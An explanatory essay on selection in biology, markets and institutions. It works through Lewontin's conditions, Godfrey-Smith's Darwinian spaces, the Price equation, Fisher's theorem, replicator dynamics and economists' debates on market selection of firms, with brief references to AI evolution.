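# Selection in Markets, Platforms and Institutions, and What It Implies for AI

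## What selection is, and how it happens without anyone choosing

Selection is the change in a population that occurs when some variants survive longer or leave more copies than others because of their traits. Biologists developed the idea to explain plants and animals. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have since applied it to firms, technologies, customs and software, and more recently to AI systems. A population can change this way even if none of its members wants or notices the change.

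Suppose a street has twenty food shops, some closing at 6 p.m. and others at 9 p.m. Rents are high, and a few shops fail every year. Those that close at nine fail less often because commuters walk past after six. New tenants know little about the trade, so they copy the surviving shops, including their closing time. After some years, most of the shops close at nine. No owner set out to change the street's hours, and the new tenants don't need to know why closing at nine works.

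The street has *variation* (shops keep different hours), *differential success* (shops with certain hours survive more often) and *heredity* (new shops resemble the ones they copy). The geneticist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions for living things in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these three conditions hold.

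The conditions allow traits to be inherited through any channel, and Lewontin expressly included cultural as well as genetic inheritance. A trait can also carry forward because it persists, as when a shop keeps last year's hours. According to *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection*, participants in experiments who could copy someone else, invent something new or reuse what they had done before mostly reused it. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can consume and one divides faster, selection still occurs, because the faster strain's share rises while both grow.

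Lewontin's "will evolve" is slightly too strong, as the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Suppose that taller individuals have more offspring, but that their offspring tend to be a little shorter than they are. The two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged. Likewise, late-closing shops might attract more imitators, while each imitator closes a little earlier than the shop it copies. The Price equation separates the two effects by splitting the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change within its members.

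### Fitness, selection pressure and niche

*Fitness* is the rate at which a variant survives and leaves copies in a given environment, so it can change when the environment does. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them. When a chemical that inhibits copying was present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, a population with equal numbers of each would have about 35 mutants for each ordinary molecule after twenty minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

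The inhibitor was a *selection pressure*, a feature of the environment that makes success depend on a trait. The evening commuters on the shops' street are another. A *niche* is the set of resources and conditions under which a variant can sustain itself. The late shop's niche includes evening customers, staff who will work the shift, and a rent that the extra sales cover. If the railway station moves, the nine o'clock shop may become the less fit of the two, even though its owner runs it as well as before. Fitness in this sense is not a measure of merit, since a shop that survives by selling stale bread to people with nowhere else to go is also fit.

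Biologists also use "fitness" for two quantities. *Realised* fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has. Many philosophers prefer the *expected* number, given the organism's traits and surroundings. An animal with an even chance of leaving none or ten has an expected fitness of five, but its realised fitness will be zero or ten, depending on luck.

### Drift, learning and design

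*Drift* is change in a population caused by chance in what gets copied. If a burst water main ruins three shops that closed at six, the street shifts towards later closing, even though closing time had nothing to do with the damage. A single street may not be enough to tell drift from selection, but if many streets near a station shift the same way, chance becomes a poor explanation. The line between the two is less sharp than textbooks suggest. Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that the events we call accidental have ordinary physical causes, and that who does well follows a more regular pattern in some cases than in others.

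*Learning* by a single member can produce the same result. An owner tries both closing times, compares the takings and keeps the better one. The street's average closing time changes, even though no shop has failed or copied another. According to the chapter, selection and learning differ in how a successful variant persists. In biological evolution it reproduces, whereas in trial-and-error learning a central mechanism, such as a brain, registers the good result and generates similar behaviour later. When a supermarket chain's head office studies sales and then sets the hours of every branch, the process is closer to learning than to selection, however many branches there are. Once rival chains imitate it, both learning and selection are happening.

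Uniformity does not prove imitation, since every owner might work out separately that commuters buy their dinner at seven. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue that people can produce and maintain a shared culture by convergent transformation, each arriving at similar forms without copying. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) treat selection models as a subset of models of how populations change, and replication models as a subset of selection models.

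*Design* relies on foresight. A landlord who studies the passenger figures and writes a nine o'clock closing time into every lease gets late hours without any bankruptcies. In most real cases, design and selection both play a part. The sociologists Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, propose treating design mainly as a source of variation. Designers supply the variants, but a variant may spread for reasons other than the ones they had in mind. One of their examples is the air-filled bicycle tyre, which its designers meant to reduce vibration. Producers later won over a different public by presenting it as a way to go faster.

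### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders before turning to wild nature, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, follows the same order. In *methodical* selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a smaller dog, and mates only the smallest animals. In *unconscious* selection, people favour some animals over others with no plan for the breed. A shepherd keeps the pups of his best dog because he will need a good dog for next year's flock, and over many generations the breed changes. In *natural* selection, nobody chooses which animals breed, and drought, disease and predators determine which ones survive to do so.

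All three meet Lewontin's conditions, which require only that variants differ in success and that offspring resemble parents. The conditions can hold wherever the variants come from, and whoever or whatever decides which of them multiply. So showing that a population undergoes selection does not show whether anyone controls the direction. Boudry and Friederich base an argument about AI on this point, comparing today's systems to domesticated animals. Many cases in markets and institutions are close to Darwin's middle kind. Shoppers pick a shop and committees pick a candidate for reasons of their own, and the population of shops or candidates can shift in a direction that was no part of those reasons. This is *unintended selection* when the shift is towards a trait that the people who made the rule or built the environment did not aim for.

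### Darwinian spaces

Bacteria, spaniels and grocers can all satisfy the same three conditions, so we can infer little from the conditions alone about what a process can achieve. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a set of axes, each a matter of degree. Two of them are the supply of variation and how much one member's success reduces the others' prospects. Most of the discussion concerns three other axes.

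*Fidelity of copying* (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. When it is very low, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate, which biologists call error catastrophe. Perfect copying introduces no new variants.

*Smoothness of the fitness landscape* (C) is a property of an imagined map of all possible variants, where similar variants are close together and height represents fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small change in fitness, so a population can climb step by step. On a rugged one, similar variants differ greatly in fitness, and a population can get stuck on a poor variant because every small change makes it worse.

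*Dependence of success on intrinsic traits* (S) is the extent to which members of a population do well because of what they are like rather than where they are. In Godfrey-Smith's example, if a possum's success depends on where it lives, and its young settle nearby, the population can move to better ground, but little else can evolve. Similarly, if a shop survives because it is beside a station exit, its neighbours gain nothing by copying its awning.

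Populations that score high on all of these are *paradigm* cases, able to build complex new structures. Others are minimal or marginal, and a population can move from one category to another. The cells of an animal descend from free-living cells whose success in competition depended on their own traits. Inside a body, a cell line's chance of reaching the next generation depends largely on its position in the embryo, so selection among cells achieves little. Godfrey-Smith calls this shift away from the paradigm case *de-Darwinizing*. Something similar happens to the street if one company buys all twenty shops and sets their hours.

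In a review symposium on the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, combine high praise with objections to the axes. Kim Sterelny doubts that "intrinsic" is well defined. A rat's food preferences depend on its mother and its early experience as well as its genes, so it is unclear whether they count as intrinsic. The problem is worse for firms, because a firm's reputation exists partly in its customers' minds. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that the axes are hard to measure. A landscape that is moderately smooth throughout and one that is half flat and half jagged could receive the same average score, although populations on them would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith had conceded that the scores may have to be as coarse as "high" and "low", and offered the space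 as an aid to thought, which O'Connor accepts.

Outside biology, it also matters a great deal whether variation is *blind* or *directed*. Mutations arise without regard to what would help, whereas engineers have some idea of what a change will do and can go straight to a very different design. Boudry and Friederich add that selection can be blind or directed too, and they consider this more consequential. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports Godfrey-Smith's view that transmission becomes less Darwinian the more it depends on the intelligence of the individuals involved. Selection can still contribute in such cases, because a useful variant that has become common gives people more chances to find the next improvement.

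The other dimension is the route of inheritance. *Vertical* inheritance runs from parents to offspring and produces a branching tree. *Horizontal* inheritance runs between contemporaries, and *oblique* inheritance comes from older members who are not one's parents. Both create links between separate branches, and both weaken the connection between how widely a trait spreads and how well its carriers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* observes that oblique transmission allows a trait to spread even though it lowers its carriers' fitness. For example, a fashionable loyalty scheme can spread to every shop on a street while losing them all money, provided that owners copy it faster than it puts them out of business.

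Coarse scores are enough to tell four familiar populations apart.

| Population | Copying | Fitness landscape | Success depends on own traits | New variation | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | High fidelity | Fairly smooth | Largely | Blind | Vertical, with much horizontal gene transfer |
| Dog breeds | High fidelity | Fairly smooth, shaped by breeders' wishes | Largely, on traits breeders value | Mostly blind, though breeders direct the selection | Vertical |
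| Firms | Loose | Often rugged | Partly; location and timing count | Mostly directed | Heavily horizontal |
| Software | Exact until someone edits it | Rugged; one wrong character can stop a program | Partly; an existing user base counts | Mostly directed | Heavily horizontal |

A high score on one axis is not enough. Most computer viruses copy themselves very accurately and at different rates, but Boudry and Friederich class them as marginal because they have no source of mutation. In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, the economist Richard Nelson discusses a flexible position on technology and business practice, which holds that variation and selection operate there as they do in biology, though the details may differ widely. One can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to cover a cultural case, as *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*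 remarks, so the question is how much the label helps.

### Elster's objection

Explaining a trait by selection means claiming that it exists because of what it does. Arctic animals have white fur because white ancestors escaped detection more often and left more young. Social scientists have often explained practices this way without supplying the history of how they were selected. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster objected that a practice's usefulness to a group does not explain the practice unless someone shows a feedback loop through which the benefit keeps the practice going.

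Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa set out Elster's schema. A practice X is explained by its function F for a group Z only if:

1. F is an effect of X;
2. F benefits Z;
3. the people who produce X do not intend F;
4. the members of Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it;
5. F maintains X by a causal loop that passes through Z.

Most functional explanations break down at the fifth condition, which their proponents assume without demonstrating. The sociologist Robert Merton, for example, argued that Hopi rain ceremonies persist because they strengthen kinship ties. The ceremonies may well strengthen those ties and benefit the group, but neither effect need be the reason they continue. To support Merton's explanation, one would have to find, say, that communities that gave up the ceremonies tended to break apart, or that closer ties brought more people back the following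 year. Philip Pettit calls this problem the empty black box in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000). Biologists can point to natural selection as the mechanism, but most functional explanations in social science have no obvious counterpart.

Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa keep the demand for a mechanism but think the third and fourth conditions were a mistake. Very few recurring practices have benefits that nobody intends or recognises, and an explanation that requires hidden benefits is hard to refute. This seems right for the street of shops. A tenant who closes at nine because she has noticed that late shops last longer is still part of a loop of survival and imitation. Showing that this loop exists would require a record of which shops failed, what hours they had kept, and whose hours the new tenants adopted. If the failures were unrelated to closing time, something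 else moved the street to nine o'clock, however well the hours suit the commuters.

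## How to calculate the effect of selection

If someone did record when each shop on the street closed for the day, whether it survived, and which older shop each new tenant copied, the Price equation could turn that record into two numbers, one for selection and one for everything else. George Price published the equation in 1970 and a more general version in 1972. It requires only a measurable trait and a known ancestry, so researchers have proposed versions for cultural change and for learning in the brain, as *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* notes.

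### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Divide a population into types and number them i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the start, type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ. Its fitness wᵢ is the number of descendants per member or, for a firm, the factor by which it grows. Average fitness is w̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ. At the end, the share of the population that descends from type i is

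qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

Let zᵢ′ be the average trait among those descendants, and Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ the difference from their ancestors. The label follows ancestry, so a new shop that copies a nine o'clock shop counts as its descendant even if it closes at half past eight. The change in the average trait is

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ rearranges this into

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′Δzᵢ

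The first sum is the change that would occur if the types' shares shifted but every line of descent kept its trait. The second adds up the changes within the lines and gives more weight to those that have grown. Substituting for qᵢ′ yields the usual form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)Δz]

E is the average over the starting population. Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when members with above-average fitness tend to have above-average trait values. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

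Take three firms of equal size. The more productive ones grow faster, and each firm also improves by 0.5.

| Firm | Productivity before | Growth factor | Share before | Share after | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 10.5 |
| B | 12 | 1.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.5 |
| C | 14 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 14.5 |

Average productivity rises from 12 to 12.633. The mean growth factor is 1, so the selection term is the average of (−0.1)(−2), (0)(0) and (0.1)(2), or 0.133. Improvement within firms adds 0.5. Selection therefore accounts for 21 per cent of the change. Economists use similar calculations to study real industries.

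A firm that closes has a fitness of zero, so the calculation already covers it. New firms with no ancestor require an extra term, and Frank gives a simplified version of an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that includes one. Suppose new firms with a productivity of 9 make up a tenth of the industry at the end. The change in average productivity is then 0.9 × 0.633 + 0.1 × (9 − 12) = 0.27. The new firms reduce the gain by more than half, although the gain among the three older firms is still 0.633.

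The split also depends on which version of the equation is used. If the firms instead improve by 0, 0.5 and 1.0, with the growing firm improving most, average productivity rises by 0.667. The standard equation assigns 0.133 of this to selection and 0.533 to improvement, because it weights each firm's improvement by its growth. An equally exact version pairs fitness with the later trait values and leaves the improvements unweighted, which gives 0.167 and 0.5. This raises selection's share from a fifth to a quarter. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the second version because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term, while Frank uses whichever suits the problem. Anyone comparing two published figures for selection should check that both use the same version.

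### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is true by definition. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have likened it to the footballer's advice that to win you must score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection. Price himself had lost some of his enthusiasm for the equation by 1973. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

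The selection term illustrates his complaint. It equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, so strong pressure on firms that hardly differ can give the same 0.133 as weak pressure on firms that differ greatly.

Drift can also produce that figure, for instance if firm C grew only because a fire closed a rival's warehouse. To exclude drift, Gardner replaces realised fitness in the equation with expected fitness, but three firms are far too few to estimate expected fitness.

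### Fisher's theorem

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the selection term becomes

Var(w) / w̄

The variance of the three firms' growth factors is 0.0067. If the firms keep those growth factors, the average rises from 1 to 1.0067 because firm C now has a larger share. This is a version of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fisher equated the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that the increase over a whole generation is the variance divided by mean fitness. The rate of increase equals the variance itself only if fitness means an instantaneous growth rate.

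A variance cannot be negative, so selection alone never lowers average fitness in this calculation, and it has no effect once all members are equally fit. But the full Price equation has a second term, here the change in fitness between members and their descendants, which can be negative. Price concluded that Fisher had meant his theorem to cover only the part of the change due to selection. Most mathematical population geneticists now accept the theorem as true in that sense, according to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, but many doubt that a statement about part of the change has much biological significance.

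### When copies are worse than their originals

Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so copying errors lower average fitness while selection raises it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from this standard biological case to build a model of AI. With copying errors, the type that multiplies fastest may not last.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, show why with two types. The first leaves three offspring and the second leaves two. Mutated offspring of the first type become the second type, and mutated offspring of the second type die. What matters is how many *unmutated* offspring each parent leaves. Suppose the first type mutates twice as often as the second:

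- At mutation rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the first type leaves 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 true copies and the second 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The first type persists.
- At 50 and 25 per cent, both leave 1.5.
- At 60 and 30 per cent, the first leaves 1.2 and the second 1.4. The first type disappears, although the population as a whole goes on growing.

Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*. On the fitness landscape, the first type is on a high, narrow peak, where a small copying error greatly reduces fitness. The second is on a lower but broader plateau, where such errors do less harm.

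*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested the idea on computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The experimenters bred 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors. One population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common program from the high-mutation population. The experimenters then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower copier won once the mutation rate was high enough. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have supported the same prediction.

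"Survival of the flattest" seems better described as a form of "survival of the fittest" than as a contradiction of it. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that resistance to copying errors is a component of fitness, alongside speed of replication. For example, a restaurant format that needs a gifted cook may earn more per branch than a burger stand and still lose market share to it, if the food is bad at most of its new branches. A population can sometimes stay on a high fitness peak by becoming more resistant to mutation. In the simulations of *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, organisms could do this when their genes interacted less and each gene affected fewer traits.

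### When success changes the environment

Average fitness can also stay the same when copying is perfect. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, imagines a habitat with room for two million organisms, half of an old type and half of a new type that multiplies 1.7 times as fast. After one round there are 1,259,260 of the new type and 740,740 of the old. Eventually the old type dies out. Each organism of the new type then only replaces itself, because the habitat is full. Average fitness is therefore 1, as it was before the new type appeared.

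Kokko splits the change into two parts. First, a rare newcomer among old-type rivals would leave 1.7 descendants while each rival leaves 1, a gain of 0.7. Second, replacing those rivals with copies of the newcomer cancels that gain. Fisher called the second part "deterioration of the environment", which is confusing because the climate and food supply may not have changed. Each organism just faces stronger competitors. *Host–parasite coevolution* includes a passage showing that Fisher expected losses of this kind to roughly offset the gains from selection.

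The loss can also exceed the gain. To follow such a case over time, one needs the *replicator equation*, which Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives in a few steps. Let the number of members of type i grow at a rate fᵢ per member, where fᵢ may depend on how many there are of every type. Its share pᵢ of the population then changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = (fᵢ − f̄)pᵢ

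where f̄ is average fitness. A type's share grows as long as it does better than average, even if everyone is doing badly.

Suppose each shop on a long street has one neighbour and can put a loudspeaker by its door. Neighbours are paired at random, so a loud shop is no more likely than a quiet one to have a loud neighbour. Two quiet neighbours earn 3 each. A loud shop beside a quiet one earns 5 and leaves its neighbour with 0. Two loud shops drive customers away and earn 1 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because a shop earns more with a loudspeaker whatever its neighbour does, yet two quiet shops each earn more than two loud ones.

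Let x be the share of quiet shops, and let each type grow at a rate equal to its average earnings:

- quiet shops earn 3x
- loud shops earn 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Loud shops earn 1 + x more than quiet shops at every value of x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x) and the share of quiet shops falls towards zero. Average earnings are 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 when every shop is quiet to 2.25 when half are and 1 when none are. Loud shops' earnings also fall, from nearly 5 for the first one on the street to 1 for each of them in the end.

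Fisher's theorem still gives the direct effect of selection on average earnings. When half the shops are quiet, quiet shops earn 1.5 and loud shops earn 3, so the variance in fitness is 0.5625, and selection directly raises average earnings at that rate. But the quiet share is also falling at a rate of 0.375, which makes every shop more likely to have a loud neighbour and lowers average earnings at a rate of 1.3125. Overall, average earnings fall at a rate of 0.75. *The purpose of adaptation* describes the same pattern among selfish animals, where selection directly raises fitness but the spread of selfishness lowers it by more.

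The outcome depends on the payoffs, which the street's rules can change. A fine of more than 2 for using a loudspeaker would give quiet shops the higher payoff at every value of x, and under the same equation their share would then grow.

### Traits that change without being rewarded

Selection on one trait also moves other traits that vary with it. Biologists call this a *correlated response*. To calculate it, write relative fitness (w/w̄) as a regression on two traits:

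w/w̄ = constant + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + error

Each β is a *selection gradient*, the effect of one trait on relative fitness with the other held fixed. Frank puts this regression into the selection term of the Price equation, which gives for the first trait

Δz̄₁ = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold made this approach popular in the 1980s. For any number of traits, the formula is

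Δz̄ = Gβ

β is the list of gradients, and G is a table with the traits' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. G includes only variation that successors inherit. With a single trait, the formula reduces to the *breeder's equation*, in which the response is the heritable fraction of the variation multiplied by the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population.

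Imagine call centres that win contracts according to how many calls they answer per hour. Clients pay no attention to how many problems get solved. Measure both traits in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1, and let their covariance be −0.6, since faster centres tend to solve fewer problems. The gradient is 0.5 on speed and zero on problems solved. If new centres copy old ones faithfully, then

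- speed changes by 1 × 0.5 + (−0.6) × 0 = 0.5
- problems solved change by (−0.6) × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = −0.3

No client wanted fewer solutions or penalised a centre for providing them. If new centres inherited only half of the variation, the changes would be half as large: speed would rise by 0.25 and problem-solving would fall by 0.15. For problem-solving to stay the same, clients would have to reward it with a gradient of 0.3, and speed would then rise by 0.32 instead of 0.5.

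If an observer recorded only contracts and problems solved, they would find that centres solving more problems grew more slowly, with a slope of −0.3, and might conclude that clients disliked good service. The regression can separate the effects of the two traits only if someone has measured both.

A regression slope can mislead even when nothing is missing from the data. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows this with an artificial population in which parents have scores p from 0 to 1 and leave 1 + p² offspring on average. Fitness therefore depends on the square of the score and has no linear part, yet a straight-line fit gives a slope of 0.984, and the Price equation built on that slope balances exactly. The warning sign is that the slope depends on who is in the population. It would be about 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Van Veelen therefore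 wants researchers to choose the regression by ordinary statistical tests of fit, and to distrust supposed constants that change with the population. This advice matters most for forecasts, because Gβ is a calculation for one step, and selection changes the variances and covariances before the next.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, points out that many learning algorithms, including some that train neural networks, also multiply a slope by a matrix that rescales the step. Engineers choose this matrix, whereas in a natural population it consists of whatever variation exists.

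### Selection between groups and within them

In the loudspeaker example, quiet and loud shops were equally likely to have a quiet neighbour. But those who share a trait are often grouped together, and then a trait that does worse than the alternative within every group can still become more common overall. We can see this by counting the shops and their imitators after a year in two shopping districts that start with 400 shops each.

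| District | Quiet shops | Loud shops | All shops | Quiet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 → 375 | 100 → 145 | 400 → 520 | 75% → 72.1% |
| South | 100 → 55 | 300 → 225 | 400 → 280 | 25% → 19.6% |
| Both | 400 → 430 | 400 → 370 | 800 → 800 | 50% → 53.75% |

Quiet shops lose ground in both districts but gain overall, because the mostly quiet district grows while the other shrinks. The selection term of the Price equation splits accordingly:

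selection = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within each group

W and Z are a group's average fitness and average trait, and overall mean fitness is 1. The trait is 1 for a quiet shop and 0 for a loud one. The districts' growth factors are 1.3 and 0.7 and their quiet shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the between-group part is (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25)/2 = 0.075. Within each district, loud shops grow by 0.2 more than quiet ones, so the within-group part is 0.75 × 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.0375. The sum is 0.0375, which is the rise of 3.75 percentage points in the quiet share shown in the table. The two parts would have cancelled if the gap within districts had been 0.4. If both districts had started with the same mix, the between-group part would have been zero and the quiet share would have fallen.

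A regression on the same data gives the same total. Here a shop's growth factor equals 0.4, minus 0.2 if it is quiet, plus 1.4 times the share of shops in its district that are quiet. That share averages 62.5 per cent for quiet shops and 37.5 per cent for loud ones, a difference of 0.25. Quietness spreads because 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, which is greater than 0.2. This is *Hamilton's rule*, which says that a trait spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (rb > c). The net effect of 0.15, multiplied by the trait's variance of 0.25, is again 0.0375. Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that there was little substance to biologists' decades of argument over them.

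Researchers still disagree about what should count as group selection. Suppose quiet shops grow by a factor of 1.2 and loud ones by 0.8 in every district. Quiet shops' share rises by 0.1, and the covariance split assigns 0.025 of that to selection between districts, although a shop's district has no effect on its growth. An alternative, *contextual analysis*, uses the regression instead and would put the group effect at zero. Gardner objects that contextual analysis treats the individual as the unit of selection throughout, and so does not measure group selection in the traditional sense. The two methods measure different things, and a planner who wants to know whether moving a shop to North would help it needs the regression, because the covariance split can show a between-district effect even when moving would not help the shop.

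## Selection among firms in markets

Economic theory usually assumes that firms maximize profit. In 1939 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes the long controversy that followed. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, tried to resolve it by arguing that the theory's predictions could hold even if it was wrong about how managers make decisions, because markets remove the firms that do badly.

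### Rational markets without rational managers

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins by arguing that maximising profit is not a well-defined goal when managers cannot foresee the future. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap, so a manager cannot pick the action with the highest profit. One plan may offer a higher average return but a greater risk of large losses, and the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which plan to choose. To survive, however, a firm only needs to make a profit above zero and do better than its actual rivals, regardless of how it does so.

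Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each picking a road at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't know. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver changes route. He applied the same reasoning to wages. When wages rise, every employer may truthfully tell a survey that they have not adjusted their workforce. But firms that already used less labour per machine will have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry ends up using less labour.

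Survival can also be pure luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and a dozen or so would last a thousand years if the players' heirs carried on the game. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore no evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

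Alchian then reintroduced deliberate behaviour. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and some innovate by copying imperfectly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that a business whose habits happen to be consistent with profit maximisation will gain the resources to expand, while other businesses will lose theirs. He concluded that economists may treat firms "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns". This is a much stronger claim than Alchian's, which was that markets select the best of what firms actually try. That may be far from the best they could have tried.

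### What Penrose and Winter found missing

Edith Penrose argued in a 1952 reply to Alchian that firms compete because people want profits and start businesses to get them, whereas animals compete because they produce more young than their food supply can support. A theory that leaves out the profit motive therefore cannot assume that firms will compete. Penrose also doubted that economists could know the conditions for survival if the people running firms did not. And firms spend a good deal of effort trying to change their environment rather than simply submitting to it.

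Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for Friedman's argument to work. A firm that does the right thing this year must do it again next year, because selection can favour a lasting habit but not a lucky guess. Profitable firms must also expand, which they won't if their owners take the money out. Even then, the survivors' habits have been tested only under the conditions that actually occurred. A shop that always adds 40 per cent to its costs may charge the right price for years, then the wrong one once a competitor opens next door. This is a problem for Friedman's argument because economists use profit maximisation mainly to predict how firms will respond to change.

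### Nelson and Winter's model

Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory around these missing pieces in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Its central idea is the *routine*, a firm's settled way of doing something, such as making steel, setting prices or deciding how much to spend on research. Routines persist because staff go on doing what they did before, and so they play the part of genes. In the book's model of competition through innovation, each firm has some capital and a technique that determines how much a unit of capital produces. Every period has the same steps:

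1. Each firm produces as much as its capital and technique allow, and total output determines the price.
2. The price and the firm's costs determine its profit.
3. Firms search for better techniques. The more a firm spends on research, the likelier it is to discover a new technique or to succeed in copying the industry's best. It switches only if what it finds is better than what it has.
4. Profitable firms invest and grow, while the capital of unprofitable firms wears out and they shrink.

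A simplified version without search has two firms. Firm A produces 1 unit of goods per unit of capital and firm B produces 1.2. Each unit of capital costs 0.8 to run, including wear. Customers spend 198 in total each period, and both firms reinvest all their profits.

| Period | Price | A's capital | A's profit per unit of capital | B's capital | B's profit per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
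| 1 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 110 | −0.05 | 128 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 105 | −0.08 | 141 | 0.07 |

Firm A makes a profit at first and then a loss, though it works just as well as before, because both firms, especially B, have grown and pushed the price below A's costs. If A had copied B's technique before the second period, both firms would have earned about 0.03 per unit of capital in that period. A would have avoided its loss, B would have earned less, and customers would have paid 0.69 instead of 0.75.

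No firm in the model calculates an optimum. In another of the book's models, which Nelson and Winter compared with American growth figures for 1909 to 1949, firms search for new techniques only when their return on capital falls below 16 per cent. Otherwise they keep their existing routines. Such an industry can look as if its firms maximised profit, but only if someone has found the best technique and the firms using it keep reinvesting what they earn.

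### Whether profit maximisers survive

Profit maximisation can itself cause that last condition to fail. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models an entrepreneur who raises capital, earns an uncertain income and decides how much to pay out to investors. The firm fails if its capital runs out. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected value of all payouts, with later ones counting for less. Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so above some level another pound is worth more to the investors than to the firm. The best policy is to pay out nothing while capital is below that level and to pay out any excess above it. Capital therefore never exceeds that level, and a long enough run of losses is certain to exhaust it eventually.

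A toy example shows how much a firm's payouts can affect its survival. A firm starts with 5 units of capital, and each year it gains one with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. If it pays out everything above 5, it is certain to go bankrupt eventually, after 74 years on average. A second firm has the same starting capital and odds, but pays out each gain with probability 1/6 and otherwise keeps it. This firm has a 67 per cent chance of never going bankrupt, because the gains it keeps exceed its losses on average.

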